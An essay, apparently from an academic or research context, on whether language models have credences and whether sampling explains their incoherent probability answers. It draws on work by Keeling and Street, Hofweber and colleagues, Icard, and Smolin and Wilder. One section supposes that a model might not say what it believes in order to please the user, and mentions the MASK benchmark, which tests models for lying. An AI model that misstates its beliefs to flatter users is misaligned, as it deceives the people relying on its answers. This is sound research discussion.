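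*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) formally distinguishes a model's credence in an answer from the rate at which the model generates that answer, and calls the assumption that the two are equal "sampling faithfulness". Researchers who infer a model's confidence from repeated answers usually make this assumption without saying so. If the measured rates break a law of probability, either the credences are incoherent or the rates don't match them.

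Their main experiment shows how hard it is to tell these apart. They asked a Qwen reasoning model two-step questions, then gave it the answer to the first step and asked only the second. They reasoned that the model's confidence should not fall, because the remaining question is easier, but it fell in 31% of cases. They attribute this to the model rather than the measurement. By their own criterion, that attribution would require a measure that stays the same when a question is rephrased, but theirs shifted by 0.16 on average.

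A coherent model could also fail this test. Suppose it is 95% sure that a composer was born in France, and so 95% sure that the capital of the composer's native country is Paris. If it is then told that the country is Burkina Faso, it may be only 40% sure what the capital is. Its confidence has fallen because it was wrong about the composer's birthplace, which is a factual error rather than a failure of coherence.

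Matta and colleagues add that, for anyone who needs coherent probabilities from a model, the problem is equally bad under both explanations. They are right, and this limits the defence. A doctor using a model gains little from learning that its underlying probabilities are better than the ones it reports.

### Do researchers mean it literally?

The defence would be irrelevant if researchers used "credence" only as shorthand. Keeling and Street consider two things it might stand for. One is the probability of the next token, but researchers also attribute credences about films and medicine. The other is a useful number that engineers can extract from a model, whether or not it reflects any state of the model. This doesn't fit the stated aim of many researchers, who want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. A model could give well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated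 person, and these researchers say that would not be enough.

Keeling and Street conclude that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean literally that the models have the same kind of mental state that people have. Such claims are true only if the states exist and help to cause the model's behaviour. It isn't enough that an economist could describe the model's choices *as if* it had credences.

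Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's reports about its own confidence are weak evidence, since it has learned to reproduce human language. A better argument is that credences would explain some of its abilities. For example, a model that finds its way around a simulated building and then describes the layout might have degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in text might explain the same performance. Probes that detect whether a statement is true are also inconclusive. As they point out, a probe would also succeed if the model had desires about the statements and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with truth.

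That assessment dates from 2024, and the evidence on choices has since improved. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number per case predicted most of the decisions of the strongest models they tested. This strengthens the case for credences as an explanation, but Smolin and Wilder claim only that the number predicts decisions. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Supporting the causal claim that Keeling and Street describe also requires evidence from inside the network.

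### Which models ought to be coherent?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether incoherence is a fault in a language model. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is *arational*, because no standard of rationality applies to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is also arational, even if it represents the world. A false belief is defective because it is false, but a false representation in such a model may still do its job, which is to help predict text.

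Further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its states acquire the function of being true and, according to Hofweber and colleagues, can then count as beliefs. They concede that people can reward only what they themselves believe to be true.

Once a model aims at truth, a standard argument for coherence applies. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. We can measure the inaccuracy of each credence by its squared distance from the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 total 0.50 either way, so they are more accurate. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate by this measure, whichever propositions are true.

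Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence in a proposition, using the normalised principle. Keeling and Street reject this principle because it leaves out answers such as "probably", but Hofweber and colleagues exclude such phrases deliberately. They want to ask whether a model that says "I am certain" really has a high credence, and they couldn't if the phrase itself helped to fix the credence.

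Hofweber and colleagues' definition leaves little room for the sampling defence. The defence can explain why a model's answer changes from "yes" to "no" while its credence stays the same. But if the model's credences for p and not-p add up to 1.2, the credences themselves are incoherent, and the model has no other, coherent set that its answers could be misreporting. Hofweber and colleagues accept that credences can be incoherent, because they treat coherence as a standard for credences and not as part of what a credence is. Their view therefore undermines the argument from inconsistency without appeal to sampling.

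A language model's incoherent answers may come from its training text rather than from sampling. Unlike the world people learn from, this text is full of contradictions, so a model with contradictory beliefs may have failed to be rational or may have learned its text well. To distinguish these possibilities, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text with a controlled amount of incoherence. They report that in related experiments, the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text. If a model learned its incoherence from the text, averaging its answers would not reveal a coherent state underneath.

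### One agent or many?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to attribute representations than beliefs to language models. They argue that the models meet the main philosophical conditions for representing the world. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states from which a probe could read the positions of the pieces with an error rate of 1.7%.

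They think it is an open question whether language models meet a further condition, that beliefs combine with desires to produce action. Coding agents now break a large task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails, and this behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But the user sets the goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced competing tendencies instead of a unified set of desires.

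They call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent. If so, contradictory answers from two conversations are no more incoherent than a disagreement between two people. This would explain why stronger models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* were mostly coherent within a dialogue but often incoherent across dialogues.

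But treating each conversation as a separate agent would also change what repeated questioning measures. A hundred answers from a hundred conversations would be an opinion poll, and their average might not be any agent's credence. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict its decisions after another, which suggests that the agents, if there are many, have a good deal in common.

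Their other reply is that a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different conversations because it doesn't always say what it believes. This could explain why models change their answers under pressure, but not why a model gives different answers to an identical prompt, since with the same goal and the same user it should tell the same lie.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, also distinguishes what a model believes from what it says. It attributes a belief only when a model answers several related questions consistently, which larger models did more often. Requiring consistency is a sensible precaution in a test of lying, but it can't help the sampling defence, which is about the inconsistent answers that this requirement excludes.

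A third reply, the sampling defence, is that there is one agent with one state, and the answers are imperfect readings of that state. Whether this is plausible depends on how closely the way a model produces an answer resembles mental sampling.

### When chance comes in

In the Bayesian sampler, chance affects which cases come to mind before a person makes a judgment, whereas in a language model that answers immediately, chance only selects a token after the network has scored them all.

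| | Person, on the Bayesian sampler | Model that answers at once | Model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance selects | Imagined or remembered cases | The words of the answer | The words of the reasoning, then those of the answer |
| When it does so | Before the judgment | After the network has scored the possible tokens | Largely before the answer |
| How an answer results | The person counts the cases and adjusts the count | The selected words are the answer | The network takes in the reasoning and scores possible answers |

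Because of this difference, token sampling can explain why answers vary, but not why they are pulled toward 0.5 or why a conjunction fallacy survives averaging. Suppose the network gives "70%" a probability of 0.6 and "80%" a probability of 0.4. Over many conversations the answers will average 74%, and the network's scores fix that average before any token is sampled. If the average for "A and B" is higher than the average for A, the cause must lie in the scores. Incoherence at a temperature of 0 is therefore awkward for the analogy.

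A defender can reply that the timing doesn't matter for yes-or-no questions, because a model that says "yes" with a probability of 0.7 behaves exactly like a person who imagines one case and reports it. But the person samples because they have no other access to the probability. The network has already computed the 0.7 before the draw, so the draw adds noise and saves no effort, and the reason for expecting a sensible mind to sample doesn't apply.

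Reasoning models fit the sampling account better. The model samples the early steps of its reasoning, and these affect which considerations it takes up and what it finally answers. As in the autocorrelated Bayesian sampler, each step depends on the ones before, so a run can stay close to where it began. An irrelevant number in the prompt could bias an answer by giving the reasoning a bad starting point.

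Even so, reasoning is usually an argument rather than a set of imagined outcomes, and no part of it has to correspond to counting outcomes. Potash also found that longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent, whereas a larger sample should.

When a model sees its own earlier answers, chance can also affect its probabilities before it answers again. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 conference paper, had models answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single sequence and computed the exact probability of each option at every step. A coherent model should not be able to predict which way its own answers will move its probabilities, because those answers contain no new information about the world. Suppose it gives option B a probability of 0.60. If answering B would raise that to 0.70 and answering anything else would lower it to 0.45, the average is (0.6 × 0.70) + (0.4 × 0.45)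 = 0.60, as it should be.

At first, the models broke this rule and their probabilities drifted, but after enough answers the probabilities settled into a coherent distribution. One would hope to see this pattern if repeated sampling brought out a stable underlying state, but it could also arise if the model simply continued the pattern of the earlier answers. The rule also concerns only how one probability changes over a sequence, so following it doesn't show that the model's probabilities for A and for "A and B" are consistent with each other.

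### A dial on the outside

Keeling and Street's objection that users control the temperature is also relevant to the comparison with people, since nobody can directly adjust how random a person's answers are.

The best reply is that outside conditions affect human answers too. People under time pressure seem to draw fewer samples, which changes the spread of their answers but not the underlying probability. Temperature is easier to correct for. With only two possible tokens, the log-odds at a temperature of 1 are the observed log-odds multiplied by the temperature. A researcher who sees "yes" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 can calculate that the figure would be 70% at a temperature of 1. There is no simple formula for long reasoning, where the temperature affects every token.

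A harder question is why the value at a temperature of 1 should be the credence. Icard identifies credence with the propensity of an internal model to produce an outcome, but we can add a temperature to his network of furniture too, and changing it changes the propensities without changing the weights. When x, the sum of the active weights on the chair, is 2, the chair comes on with a probability of 0.88. Dividing x by a temperature of 0.5 raises that probability to 0.98, and dividing x by a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.73.

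A language model has definite propensities only once someone has chosen a sampling temperature, whereas in a brain whatever plays that role is part of the system. If the model's credences were its propensities at the current temperature, lowering it to near zero would make the model nearly certain of almost everything. To avoid this, a defender of the sampling account has to single out one temperature as the right one, and even the value used in training is hard to justify for a modern chatbot.

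### A probability that fits anything

Someone looking for a coherent state behind a model's answers can nearly always find one. Wilder observes in a blog post, *Do LLMs have beliefs*, that any behaviour makes sense if one attributes sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. Smolin and Wilder make the same point about their own method, where a single number can encode any behaviour if there are no limits on how it relates to the answers. For example, the digits after the decimal point in 0.1011 could stand for the answers "yes", "no", "yes" and "yes", and the number would then fit those answers perfectly without being a credence.

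The Bayesian sampler can be abused in the same way. If a researcher may choose a new number of samples for every question, almost any set of average answers is compatible with some coherent probabilities. The defence is useful only if the researcher fixes the underlying probabilities and the shrinkage constant d from some answers and then predicts others.

Suppose we already know from other questions that d is 0.1, and a model's answers average 0.34 for A and 0.26 for "A and B". The underlying probabilities are then (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.30 and (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.20. This leaves 0.10 for "A and not-B", so the model's answers for it should average 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.18. Someone who took the answers at face value would expect 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08. An average of 0.18 would support the defence, while 0.08 or 0.30 would count against it.

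Smolin and Wilder limited how the hidden number could relate to the answers, and they also tested whether their method could predict answers of a kind it had not seen. They fitted it to two of three ways of presenting a decision and predicted choices under the third, and they did the same with three subject areas. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate even when the presentation and the subject were both new, and the hidden number explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became much worse.

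This largely answers the charge that the hidden number is an artefact, but it doesn't show that the number is an undistorted probability. The method scales the hidden number to equal the model's stated probability on average. If a model had an underlying probability of 0.70 but pulled its answers toward 0.5 with d = 0.1, the method would recover 0.66 and predict the decisions just as well. The results therefore support the claim that something guides both the stated probabilities and the decisions, but not the claim that it is more coherent than the stated probabilities.

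### Changing the question, changing the speaker

Different wordings may also lead a language model to represent a situation differently. In the experiment by Matta and colleagues, the rephrased questions asked for the same facts, so the average difference of 0.16 in confidence can't reflect a difference in meaning. When they increased the number of answers per question from 4 to 16 in six models, the differences between wordings grew from 0.44 to 0.51. If the differences had come from too few answers, they should have shrunk.

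Icard accepts that people, too, may build different models for two versions of a question, and that his guarantee of coherence holds only within a single model. A defender of language models can say the same. But if every wording has its own underlying probability, then any answer trivially reflects some coherent state, and the defence explains nothing. It is informative only where changes in wording scatter the answers around a common value, as they mostly did for GLM 5.3 in Potash's test.

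An answer may also belong to a character the model is playing. A chatbot asked to speak as a Victorian doctor may express confidence in bloodletting. Even without such a request, the style of a question might lead the model to answer as a more cautious or more credulous speaker. Smolin and Wilder note that philosophers disagree about whether beliefs belong to the trained model, to a single conversation, or to a persona that may appear in many conversations.

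This can lead to incoherence without any incoherent state. Suppose a model plays either a sceptic or a believer, each with coherent credences.

| | A | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Believer | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| How often the question brings out the believer | 30% | 70% |
| Average answer | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The average answers break the conjunction rule because the more detailed question more often leads the model to answer as the believer. Averaging more answers would only make the violation clearer. A defender could say that the characters have coherent credences, but it would be hard to say what the model's own credence in A is.

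If this is happening, the answers should form two clusters, near 0.20 and 0.90, instead of spreading around one value. Telling the model to play a particular character should also make the violation disappear. When Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the profiles of hundreds of Americans, its error rates hardly changed, which suggests that characters were not the main source of incoherence in that experiment.

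### Does Icard supply the missing mechanism?

Keeling and Street's remaining doubt about repeated questioning is that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the frequencies of a model's answers reflect its credences. Icard's theory seems to offer one. If a credence just is a propensity to produce an outcome, frequencies are evidence of credences in the same way that repeated tosses are evidence of a coin's bias.

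However, Icard doesn't hold that every such propensity is a credence. He points out that we can associate a probability distribution with anything that comes to mind at random. His substantive claim is that the distribution sometimes encodes "the subject's own uncertainty". The propensities he has in mind belong to a model of the world, whereas token probabilities are propensities to produce text. A language model that continues "Once upon a time there was a" may well mention a dragon, but its propensity to write about dragons has nothing to do with a credence that dragons exist.

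His three conditions for subjective probability help to decide when the gap closes. He applies them to monkeys and the visual system as well as to people, so they don't exclude language models from the start.

The first condition is that the probabilities capture how plausible things look from the system's own point of view. A model's probabilities clearly don't meet this condition when it is writing a story. They come closer when it answers direct questions, especially if training has rewarded truthful answers in the way that Hofweber and colleagues describe. Yet a model that repeats a myth 30% of the time may be reproducing how often people repeat it. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the frequency of an answer follows the evidence when common opinion differs from it.

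Icard also requires that the probabilities respond to evidence. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the notion of evidence makes sense for language models, since they don't perceive the world. They regard changing a model's beliefs by further training or editing as an outside modification, not the model's own response to reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related worry, that a model stops learning once its training ends, and reply that models learn from what is in the prompt. For example, GPT-3 may do better on a question about Marie Curie's nationality when the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They also cite a study which found that this kind of learning resembles Bayesian inference in many ways. Current models meet Icard's condition, which requires only some responsiveness to evidence, even though Pal and colleagues' diabetes experiment shows how badly models can update.

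The third condition is that the probabilities combine with what is desirable to guide action. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that something in the strongest models does this. But they inferred the hidden number mainly from stated probabilities and decisions, and did not measure how often a model generates each answer to a factual question. Their results therefore don't show that the state guiding action is a sampling propensity.

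Some of the evidence even points against sampling. The strongest models almost always said "yes" when the hidden number was above a certain value and "no" when it was below. A model that decided by drawing a few samples would shift gradually from "no" to "yes" as the number rose. If the underlying probability of "yes" is 0.6, the majority of three samples favours "yes" only 65% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 100 samples. The weaker models did shift gradually, which is consistent with drawing few samples but also with having only a vague grasp of the case.

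Icard describes a mechanism that would do what Keeling and Street ask, but the models with the best claim to credences don't behave as though they draw only a few samples. This doesn't count against their having credences, because Icard never claimed that sampling propensities are the only kind of credence. A network that computes a probability and acts on it directly could meet all three of his conditions without sampling.
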